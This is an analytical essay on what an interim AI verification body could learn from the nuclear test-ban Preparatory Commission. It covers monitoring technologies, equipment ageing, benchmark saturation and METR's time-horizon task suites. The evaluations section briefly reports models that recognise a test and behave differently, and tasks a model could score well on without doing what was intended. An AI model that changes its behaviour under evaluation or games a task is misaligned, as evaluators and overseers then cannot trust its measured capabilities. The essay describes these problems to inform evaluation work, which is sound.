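# What an interim AI testing body can build to last while AI changes quickly

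## Interim verification bodies and the four kinds of asset they build

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep to it. In arms control it includes the instruments that collect evidence, the specialists who analyse it, the inspections that follow up doubtful cases and the rules about who may see what. States want verification because each gives something up on the understanding that the others will do the same. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements and concludes that an AI agreement would probably need effective verification as its foundation. Its clearest example of an agreement without effective verification is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspection process. The Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons despite the convention, and defectors exposed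 the programme.

A verification body can supply data without judging compliance. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, the technical secretariat collects, analyses and distributes data. It has no power to state whether a country has complied, according to FAS's *Article IV*, a US analysis of the treaty's verification rules hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Governments draw their own conclusions from the data.

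### Why states set up a body before the treaty is in force

A treaty of this sort enters into force, or takes legal effect, only when enough signatories have ratified it through their domestic procedures. This can take years, and so can building a monitoring network. If building began only once the treaty was in force, the ban would apply for a long time before anyone could check compliance. States can avoid this delay by setting up an interim body, an organisation that prepares or provisionally runs a verification system before the treaty enters into force.

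The negotiators of the test ban made early preparation hard to avoid by writing into Article IV that the verification system must be capable of its task when the treaty enters into force. They gave no figures for the performance required, and on the US reading in the FAS analysis, not every station has to be running on that day. Mayhew and Höfter report in *Navigating the CTBTO*, a brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, that the signatories felt the system would need to be fully operational by entry into force. So they set up a Preparatory Commission.

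The signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty founded its Preparatory Commission in New York on 19 November 1996. The CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996) makes every signatory a member and requires each to pay a share of the costs. The Commission has standing as an international organisation and can conclude agreements in its own name. It must develop the monitoring network and data centre and run them provisionally, recruit and train staff, draft operating manuals, obtain inspection equipment and negotiate with the states that host stations. Under the resolution, the Commission reports to the first conference of the treaty's full members on whether the system is ready, and transfers its rights, assets and obligations to the permanent organisation. It ceases to exist when that conference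 closes.

The Commission started slowly. At its first session it adopted provisional staff rules and a host agreement with Austria, then suspended the session on 22 November 1996 and postponed the remaining business until March 1997. The official CTBTO record gives lack of time as the reason. *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* (Johnson, 1996) reported that the members had failed to agree on budget, structure or personnel. The Commission therefore had some of its legal arrangements before it had a budget or a secretariat.

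Thirty years later it is still interim. The treaty can enter into force only after all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it. These states took part in the 1996 session of the negotiating conference and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. According to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), 188 states have signed the treaty and 179 have ratified it. Nine of the 44 have not ratified, and ratifications by other states cannot make up for them. Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify.

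The Commission has meanwhile become a working agency, and it already uses the initials of the organisation it is preparing, CTBTO. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists a staff of 340 from 92 countries and a 2025 budget of about $139 million. The monitoring network and data centre operate, but on-site inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very low-yield nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The monitoring data on that event are inconclusive. Daryl Kimball pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the treaty's means of settling such a question, a short-notice inspection, is not available.

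### What exists for AI

No treaty provides for the testing of advanced AI models, and no interim body is preparing to verify compliance with one. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a binding AI treaty that had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but it covers whether the use of AI respects those three principles.

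National AI institutes do the technical work. These are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Since November 2024 they have shared a forum whose ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. The forum began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (here, the Network), with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

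Some of what the Network does resembles preparatory work. Its members compare ways of testing models and have begun to agree on common guidance. But they have no treaty text to prepare for, so they don't know what they should be ready to verify, or when and to whom they would hand over the results.

Several authors have sketched what might follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) outlines an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, under which a Coalition Technical Body would have separate divisions for tracking chips and evaluating models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the political will for its scheme does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective. *We can't wait for an AI crisis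 before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, argues for an agency that would build on the Network and start with a coalition of committed states. Its argument is that waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis. An interim body for AI is still at the design stage, and the test-ban Commission is evidence of how one such design has fared.

### Methods, staff, facilities and legal arrangements

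A verification asset is anything a verification body builds and can reuse. Most of the tasks in the 1996 resolution produce assets of four kinds.

Methods are the procedures by which a verifier turns observations into findings. The Commission has to draft five operational manuals, one for each of its four monitoring technologies and one for the data centre, covering details such as data formats, laboratory calibration and the criteria for screening events. The Network completed a comparable product for AI in July 2026, a guidance document on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance on setting an evaluation's objective, choosing benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), keeping results comparable, and elicitation, which means drawing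 out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate it.

Trained staff carry knowledge that the body would otherwise have to teach again. The resolution requires a training programme for inspectors, and the Commission also holds field exercises. Mayhew and Höfter's brief mentions one in Hungary in June 2024. In AI, the equivalent staff are evaluators who are good at elicitation. Guidance can describe how to do this, but evaluators have to do it afresh for each model, trying different prompts, tools and computing budgets and recognising when a low score is the result of poor elicitation.

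Facilities are sites and equipment, such as the test-ban regime's International Monitoring System, a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. An AI body would need secure computing where testers can run models and store material that should not circulate, such as datasets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber hazards. The Canadian institute, in a post that UK AISI summarises, favours maximum transparency about evaluations but would withhold such datasets.

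Legal arrangements settle who may enter, what they may see and what equipment they may bring. The Commission signs facility agreements with the states that host its stations. The CTBTO background document, using figures from July 2023, reports that the Commission had signed agreements with 50 of the 89 host states and that 42 agreements were in force. Much of their value comes from speeding spare parts through customs and exempting them from tax, which lets engineers repair stations sooner and more cheaply.

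The AI counterpart is an access agreement, which sets the terms on which a developer or state lets a verifier see and test what it holds. Those terms are still in dispute. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on all leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators. The signatories want these evaluators to keep full editorial control, be free of company ownership and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter is not binding and is best read as a draft of what an access agreement might contain.

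A body with only one kind of asset can do little. INESIA, the French institute, has advised evaluators on how to work with limited time, compute, access and expertise. The last three correspond to facilities, legal arrangements and staff, and a shortage of any of them limits what evaluators can do, even with a good method.

### Four ways of losing value

Wear is physical deterioration. Components of monitoring stations reach the end of their operating lives, and the Commission replaces them. How to do this is well understood, and it mostly takes money, which is not always available. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) described funding problems that threatened the monitoring effort.

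A well-maintained asset can also lose its relevance because the thing it measures has changed. AI benchmarks are the standard example. When the best models all score near the maximum, which is called saturation, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, even though its questions haven't changed. Maintenance can't fix this, so someone has to design a new test.

Loss of people occurs when trained staff leave and take with them whatever they never wrote down. Their replacements need time to learn. An interim body may also have a restricted pool to recruit from. The Commission's secretariat can appoint only nationals of signatory states, so if a state withdrew its signature, the secretariat could no longer hire that state's specialists.

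Permission is the asset that somebody else can cancel. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, gave each side the right to inspect the other. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and that the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both countries still had inspectors and procedures, but each had lost the other's consent and could not restore it by spending more. Evaluators who work inside an AI company at its invitation could lose permission in the same way.

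These differences require separating an asset's physical life from its useful life. Physical life is how long the asset exists and functions, and useful life is how long it still does the job its builders intended. A benchmark is a computer file that could last indefinitely, yet it may be useful for only months. The test-ban network has a narrower gap. Mayhew and Höfter note that the Commission took over some existing national installations at the outset, and that equipment in some of the older ones no longer meets current technological standards.

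An interim body also has to deal with some assets aging before they can be used for their main purpose. The Commission has acquired equipment for inspections that nobody is yet allowed to carry out, and the CTBTO background document already lists projects to refresh items obtained earlier, including instruments for multispectral and infrared measurement. Such equipment gets some use in exercises, but renewal, the regular spending and work that keep an asset useful, has started before the first real inspection. A long wait for entry into force therefore requires renewal even where the science does not change.

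### The nuclear comparison and the objection from speed

AI governance writers have drawn on nuclear history for years, and critics have objected for nearly as long. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. They cover the early control of atomic energy, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. They discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more than any other institution. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear facilities to check that states are not building weapons.

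Hatz found that many of these authors have purposes other than finding an institution to copy. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence, to describe competition over AI. Others look for failures to avoid. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy, collapsed in part because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues take it as a warning against AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Authors also use history to show that governments once seriously considered very ambitious controls, which makes it easier to discuss such controls on AI.

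The critics point out that AI is software with uses across the economy, that private companies lead its development and that states disagree about its dangers. According to Hatz, they also object that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and that inspectors would be trying to keep up with rapidly changing software, while nuclear inspectors count tangible material.

Hatz replies that a comparison can be valuable because of the differences, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the comparison worthless, but it is not evidence that a body on the nuclear model would work, and Hatz does not offer it as such. She also allows that the most relevant analogy might change faster than the research cycle. Baker, whose work she reviews, is more hopeful about verification itself. He argues that the difficulties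 might shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before, if verifiers concentrate on hardware such as chips and develop the technical methods and institutional precedents in advance. The need for advance work is in effect an argument for starting early, as an interim body does.

Other international agreements have also had to adapt to technical change. Wasil and colleagues observe that New START had to adapt to hypersonic weapons and the Biological Weapons Convention to synthetic biology, and they recommend strong technical expertise inside any governing body. AI changes faster, but that speed affects some of a verifier's assets more than others. Of the four losses, the objection from speed mainly concerns the loss of relevance. It applies strongly to a stored set of test questions but has little bearing on a customs exemption. A company's consent to outside testing can lapse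 however fast models improve.

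## Test-ban monitoring: stable physics and ageing equipment

A nuclear explosion gives off the same kinds of signals today as it did when the test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, so the International Monitoring System (IMS) has largely avoided the loss of relevance that affects AI tests. Its problems have been worn equipment, obsolete parts and old software.

Part of an explosion's energy travels away as seismic waves through the ground, hydroacoustic waves through the sea, and infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, through the air. The explosion also creates radionuclides, which are radioactive particles and gases. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a chapter for a seismology manual, explains that the energy can pass from one medium to another. For example, an explosion on a boat produces both infrasound and hydroacoustic waves, and the hydroacoustic waves can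 turn into seismic ones.

The treaty's negotiators compared designs for the network using an illustrative explosion of one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. This helped them decide how many stations to have and how sensitive they should be. Coyne and colleagues think a state trying to hide a test would most likely carry it out underground, because a test in the air or the sea would produce clear sound signals and a lot of radioactive material. Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground.

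### Seismic monitoring and explosive yield

Each seismic station has a seismometer to measure ground motion, a digital recorder with an accurate clock, and a link to the International Data Centre in Vienna. The planned network has 50 primary stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. Most primary stations are arrays of many seismometers, and combining their readings strengthens a weak signal and gives its direction.

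The centre's software first detects signals at each station. It then matches signals from the same event across stations and estimates where and when the event happened. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the centre issues three automatic lists of events, within one, four and six hours of the first recording. Analysts then check every event on the last list. They discard false events, look for missed ones and separate events that the software has merged. About half of the listed events remain after this review.

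Most of these are earthquakes. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which typically produces small P-waves (which compress the rock as they pass) and large S-waves (which shear it). An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so its P-waves are usually larger than its S-waves. A South Korean station recorded this difference between North Korea's 2006 test and a 2002 earthquake in the same region. For distant events, the centre compares body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with surface waves. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same body-wave magnitude, the explosion has the smaller surface-wave magnitude. Depth helps too, because many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone could place a bomb. If these checks leave an event in doubt, it stays on the list of potentially suspicious events.

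Body-wave magnitude also gives a rough estimate of yield, the energy of the explosion. Intel Today's *Significant Uncertainties in the Yield Estimate of North Korea H Bomb* (2017) gives the usual relation:

m_b = A + B × log₁₀(Y)

Here m_b is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that depend on the local geology. Arms Control Wonk (2013), an arms control blog, collected several yield estimates for North Korea's test of February 2013. Aster's used A = 4.05 and B = 0.75. For a magnitude of 5.1, log₁₀(Y) is (5.1 − 4.05) / 0.75 = 1.4, which makes Y about 25 kilotons. Aster's best estimate was 20 kilotons, within a range of 15 to 40. *A new era of nuclear test verification* (Auer and Prior, 2014) gives the IMS magnitude for the same test as 4.9, for which the same formula gives about 14 kilotons.

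The constants matter even more. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) puts it at 4.55 for part of the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. With that value and the same B, the estimate for a magnitude of 5.1 falls from 25 kilotons to about 5. State of the Planet (2013) reported that Won-Young Kim, a seismologist at Columbia University, estimated roughly 7 kilotons from the same magnitude. Specialists can thus agree that a test took place even when their estimates of its yield differ by a factor of several. Since the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, an error in the yield matters less than mistaking a test for an earthquake.

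### Sound in water and air

Sound can cross an ocean in the deep sound channel, a layer roughly a kilometre down where sound travels slowly. Waves that stray from the middle of the layer bend back towards it and so avoid the surface and the seabed. Six of the 11 hydroacoustic stations use hydrophones, or underwater microphones, in triangles about two kilometres across, and differences in arrival time between the hydrophones give the direction of the sound. The other five stations are on steep-sided islands and use seismometers, which detect the sound after it has struck the coast and become a seismic wave. These stations are cheaper but less sensitive.

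Analysts sort the signals into three types: explosions in the water, earthquake vibrations that entered the sea through the seabed, and noise from sources such as icebergs, whales and survey airguns. An underwater volcano can produce the same type of signal as a bomb, so a signal classed as an explosion is not proof of a test.

Infrasound stations use at least four microbarometers, which record very small changes in air pressure. Pipes around each instrument reduce wind noise. Software then compares the recordings to distinguish pressure waves, which cross the whole array in a regular pattern, from local wind. The stations also detect volcanoes, rocket launches and meteors. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in February 2013, 20 stations detected waves that travelled twice around the Earth.

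### Radioactive xenon

Only radionuclide monitoring can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. The 80 planned radionuclide stations collect particles by pumping at least 500 cubic metres of air an hour through a filter. A detector then measures the energies of the gamma rays that isotopes on the filter emit, which identify the isotopes.

Particles from an underground test may stay trapped, but noble gases such as xenon do not react with the rock and can leak out through cracks. Forty of the stations are therefore due to have noble gas systems by the time the treaty enters into force. These systems separate xenon from the air and measure its radioactivity.

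Four xenon isotopes are the most useful. The table gives their half-lives, taken from Auer and Prior, and the share of each that would remain after 50 days of simple decay. The letter m marks a metastable, or temporarily excited, nucleus.

| Isotope | Half-life | Share left after 50 days |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | about 1 in 19 |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | about 1 in 740 |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | about 1 in 7 million |
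| Xenon-135 | 9.17 hours | effectively none |

Nuclear reactors and plants that make medical isotopes also release xenon. An explosion produces more xenon-133m and xenon-135, relative to xenon-133, than a reactor does, and analysts can detect this difference in a fresh sample. In a sample collected weeks later, both isotopes have almost completely decayed, so analysts must rely on the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133. They also use weather data to trace the air back to its possible origins. If they trace it to a known civil source, they can often rule out a test.

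### Signals and weapon design

Designers can change a bomb's weight, efficiency and yield, but the bomb still releases its energy suddenly and sends a compression wave into its surroundings. It also still depends on the fission of uranium or plutonium, which produces the xenon isotopes. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the characteristics of nuclear explosions are well understood from first principles and from testing, and the disturbances they cause obey well-known laws of physics. How an explosion interacts with the surrounding rock, water or air is less certain, but that depends mainly on the site. North Korea described its 2017 device as a hydrogen bomb, and analysts could study the explosion with the same seismic methods as the country's earlier tests.

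A state can still try to hide a test by choosing its size and place. Setting off a small device in a large cavity muffles the seismic waves, a technique called decoupling. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that a 1969 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found tests below one kiloton hard to detect, especially with decoupling. The dispute over the alleged very low-yield Chinese test of 2020 concerns the same weakness in monitoring. Specialists have known about it for more than fifty years, and no change in weapon design caused it.

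### Twenty years of trials

Scientists began trying out the monitoring methods two decades before the treaty existed. In July 1976 the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect seismic events. Console, a member of the group, describes an early system in which analysts read arrival times and wave heights off paper traces by eye and sent the measurements abroad by telex.

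The group held three large technical tests. In GSETT-1, in 1984, participants mainly exchanged such brief summaries. GSETT-2, in 1991, added recordings of the waves, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed. GSETT-3 ran from January 1995 to February 2000 and relied on a single prototype centre in Arlington. More than 50 countries provided stations, data or staff. The prototype centre started with seismic data, later took in the other three technologies, and listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins.

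Most of the events in these trials were natural earthquakes, so analysts could practise every day without anyone exploding a bomb. However, earthquakes are a better test of detecting and locating events than of recognising explosions.

The Preparatory Commission took over much of what the trials had produced. CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), from the Commission's technical committee, noted that more than 75 people had worked at the prototype centre in three years, about 40 of them from outside the United States. The Commission received the software free of charge, in a series of releases that ended in early 2002. The committee preferred computers compatible with this software, because new infrastructure could delay the transfer and make it riskier. This was a sensible way to start quickly, but it left the new centre dependent on software from the 1990s.

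The other technologies had less time to mature. Engineers had to build all the infrasound stations from scratch. Noble gas equipment was still less mature than particle equipment in 2012, when Coyne and colleagues wrote, and the Commission had certified its first noble gas systems only in 2010.

### The North Korean tests as a check

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. Auer and Prior report that, as the network grew, the number of seismic stations detecting the tests rose from 22 in 2006 (magnitude 4.1) to 59 in 2009 (magnitude 4.5) and 94 in 2013 (magnitude 4.9). The Commission gave its member states the first data on the 2013 test in little more than an hour, before North Korea had announced it.

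These counts are weaker evidence of progress than they look, because the explosions got larger as the network grew, and more stations would have detected a larger explosion even if the network had not grown. The 2013 test was also the first that infrasound stations detected, at two sites 400 and 1,200 kilometres away.

The xenon results depended partly on luck. East Asia had no IMS noble gas system in 2006, but a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon-133 consistent with a leak from the test. The network was larger by the 2009 test but detected no radioactive release. Seven to eight weeks after the 2013 test, stations at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia collected xenon that pointed to fission at the time of the explosion. At Takasaki, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 indicated an age of about 50 days. More stations improve the chance of detecting a leak, but they cannot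 detect gas that stays underground.

For North Korea's 2017 test, Intel Today listed magnitudes from 5.7 (South Korea) to 6.4 (Russia), with the Commission at 6.0. AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* reported a later estimate of about 250 kilotons that took the site's geology into account. *Relative Seismic Source Scaling Based on Pn Observations* (2022) compared recordings of the country's six tests in pairs. The waves had followed the same paths to the same South Korean receivers, so the effects of path and instrument largely cancel out, and each new test makes the earlier recordings more informative.

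North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*), and nobody has confirmed one elsewhere since then. Stations rebuilt in that time have therefore had no confirmed test to record, so their performance has to be judged from technical checks and other events, mostly earthquakes.

### What had aged by 2025

CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of 321 planned. A certified station meets all its technical and operating requirements. Another eight stations were complete but uncertified, and work had not started on 13. The network was almost 90% operational in August 2014, so it has grown little in the past decade.

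Most of the effort now goes into keeping existing stations running. In 2025, the Commission certified one new station, an infrasound station in China, and revalidated ten stations and one noble gas system. Revalidation is a new review of a station's certification after a significant change, often a renovation or new equipment. Engineers also installed five next-generation noble gas systems. In all, the Commission worked on 62 recapitalization projects, which replace or extensively renovate stations or their components, and finished 13.

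The Commission had deliberately put off some of this work. Where components proved robust, it kept them beyond their planned lives and spent the money on those more likely to fail. The policy saved money for years, but CTBTO now says that running equipment past its useful life is not viable. In 2025 the Commission made 18 urgent purchases for stations that no longer worked as required or were at risk of failing to. Auxiliary seismic stations are particularly hard to maintain because the treaty makes host states pay for their upkeep, and some developing countries struggle to do so.

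Stations with faults of this kind can still count as certified. All 11 hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, yet the northern part of the station at Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean was waiting for a cable repair that needed a specialised ship. According to CTBTO's *HA08 North repaired*, a news item from mid-2026, the repair gave the IMS full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time. The 1997 specifications called for an average of 20 years between failures of underwater equipment, marked "to be confirmed". Engineers are now developing a modular design that would let crews repair parts under water, but it needs further testing.

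Spending in 2025 was $157.96 million, of which $23.5 million, or about 15%, came from the Capital Investment Fund. This share probably understates the cost of renewal, because the projects also take up staff time. The 2026 budget is the same as the 2025 budget in nominal terms, a cut after inflation. By the end of 2025, states had paid about 84% of the dollar part of that year's contributions, down from 95% a year earlier.

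The founders did not plan for a wait this long. Bauer and O'Reilly, who both worked for the Commission, write that states expected the treaty to enter into force within a few years. The 1997 committee's first cost outline had headings for investment, running costs and staff, but none for replacing worn-out stations.

Software has aged as well. The Commission began the current phase of rebuilding its software for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data in 2019, and expected to reach major milestones in 2026. In 2025 its technical committee approved NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that works out which signals belong to the same event, to replace an older program as the starting point for analysts' reviews.

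### How far the contrast with AI holds

Renewing the equipment has been simpler because the monitoring question has stayed the same. The 1997 specifications set minimum requirements for what a station must measure and how reliably. A primary seismic station, for example, must take at least 40 samples a second and deliver at least 98% of its data. Coyne and colleagues were still using these requirements in 2012. Engineers can check a new seismometer against such requirements because the ground motion of interest has not changed. An AI testing body could replace its computers just as easily, but that would not make an outdated test relevant again.

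Although the physics stayed the same, the test-ban body had to keep studying the xenon released by civil industry. Levels of this background xenon vary widely, and analysts need to know what is normal at a station before they can recognise an unusual reading. The European Union has funded work on the background since 2008, and in 2025 the test-ban body was running three mobile noble gas systems in Japan to study it. Auer and Prior report that six producers of medical isotopes had pledged since June 2013 to reduce their emissions and share information about them.

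The Commission can also work at this pace because the question it has to answer doesn't change. Its old programs still find explosions and earthquakes, so it can spend seven years or more rebuilding its software. An AI body that took that long to replace a test would have nothing useful to run while it waited.

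## How AI evaluations lose their use

Saturation is one of four ways an AI evaluation can lose its use. Models may have seen the answers in training. Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities because they use poor prompts or a small computing budget. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. These other three problems can make scores misleading, even on a new test, whereas a saturated test still gives true scores.

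### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, and a better model may later score higher.

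Their saturation index uses the five best models. Let s₁ be the highest of the five scores and s₅ the lowest, both as fractions, and let n be the number of test items. Then:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it. The usual formula divides by n, the number of items, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n, which they call the effective sample size, so that the number of items does not dominate the result. The index lies between 0 and 1, and they describe saturation as high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

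On a benchmark of 1,000 items where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90%, the effective sample size is √1,000, or about 31.6. The standard error is then about 0.072, so R, the 0.02 gap divided by the standard error, is about 0.28, and the index is about 0.93. The index would fall below 0.7 only if the gap between the best and fifth-best models grew to roughly 4.5 percentage points.

The square root makes a large difference. If the formula used all 1,000 items, the same scores would give an index of about 0.09, which counts as low. A conventional test at the 95% level would still not separate the two models, because that would require a gap of about 2.5 points. The benchmark is in poor condition either way, but the choice of formula affects how many benchmarks count as saturated.

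### The 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, drawn mainly from developers' reports between January 2022 and November 2025. They found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 where it was very high. Because the index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, some of the 29 may have stagnated rather than saturated. The abstract of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, as listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, gives the same overall result, that nearly half are saturated.

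On its own, age had a weak effect. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the properties together, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. The figure for the newest group matters most to a body that has to plan its spending, because it shows that more than two in five of those benchmarks saturated within two years of release.

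Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of items, n. Scores of 92% and 90% would give an index of 0.78 with 10,000 items, compared with 0.93 with 1,000. More items do make small differences easier to detect, but the lower saturation doesn't mean that models take longer to master a larger test. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice questions.

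### METR's task suites

The best-documented case of an evaluation losing its usefulness is METR's set of tasks for measuring time horizons. METR is a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. To estimate a model's horizon, METR times experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rates.

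METR published its first suite in March 2025, when the best model's time horizon was about an hour. Version 1.1, released on 29 January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR had found unclear instructions, scoring errors, and tasks on which a model could score well without doing what the designers intended.

| | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
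| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over the whole period from 2019, both versions of the suite give a doubling time of about seven months, although METR did not rerun the oldest models on the new one. The added long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

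Renewing the suite also changed what it measured. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so progress since 2023 looks faster on version 1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Evaluators have no fixed reference like the ground motion that seismometers record, and they can't always rerun old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others.

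When METR released version 1.1, it acknowledged that the version contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *Progress Report December* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, already described it as "nearly saturated". Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

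Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that her colleagues could make tasks hard enough to keep measuring the best models until the end of the year. They did extend the range, with new, harder tasks that have checkable answers. On these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In January Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March she raised this to more than 100. Her January prediction looks closer so far, though the two task suites are not strictly comparable.

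The November update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new evaluations. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR has therefore extended its trend line for verifiable tasks but has no comparable line for hard-to-verify tasks, where models are weaker.

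Other AI evaluations have lost their use about as quickly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns a test suite that measures how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the suite's designers had forecast that these time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated the suite in 2026, and its time horizon was roughly estimated at 15 to 40 minutes.

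Even an experiment without a score ceiling can fail. METR has run randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, but it now considers the method unreliable. According to its progress report, some developers later declined to take part, or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save them time, so the results understated the benefit. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time for any single task hard to interpret.

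### How much life a suite has left

A doubling time allows a rough forecast of when a suite will run out. Let h be the best model's current horizon, d the doubling time and L the length of the longest tasks in the suite. After t months the horizon will be h × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to L and solving for t gives:

t = d × log₂(L/h)

If the longest tasks are 16 times as long as the current horizon, the horizon has to double four times to reach them. That takes 28 months if it doubles every seven months, and 14.4 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

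In March 2025, METR estimated the time horizon at about an hour. Most of the tasks behind the estimate took people eight hours or less, which left room for three doublings. At the seven-month doubling time METR was then reporting, the suite would have lasted 21 months. At the rates METR later estimated with version 1.1, it would have lasted 13 months on the trend since 2023, or nine on the trend since 2024. METR described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated after about 11 months. A testing body that had planned around the seven-month rate would have expected almost twice as much time as it got.

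A test suite loses its use gradually. When the best model's time horizon, h, equals the length of the longest tasks, L, the model still fails about half of those tasks, so the suite still provides some information. But estimates become imprecise well before then, because the suite has only a few tasks near that length. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or 3.6 doublings. At the latest doubling time, that makes the remaining life of any suite uncertain by about 13 months.

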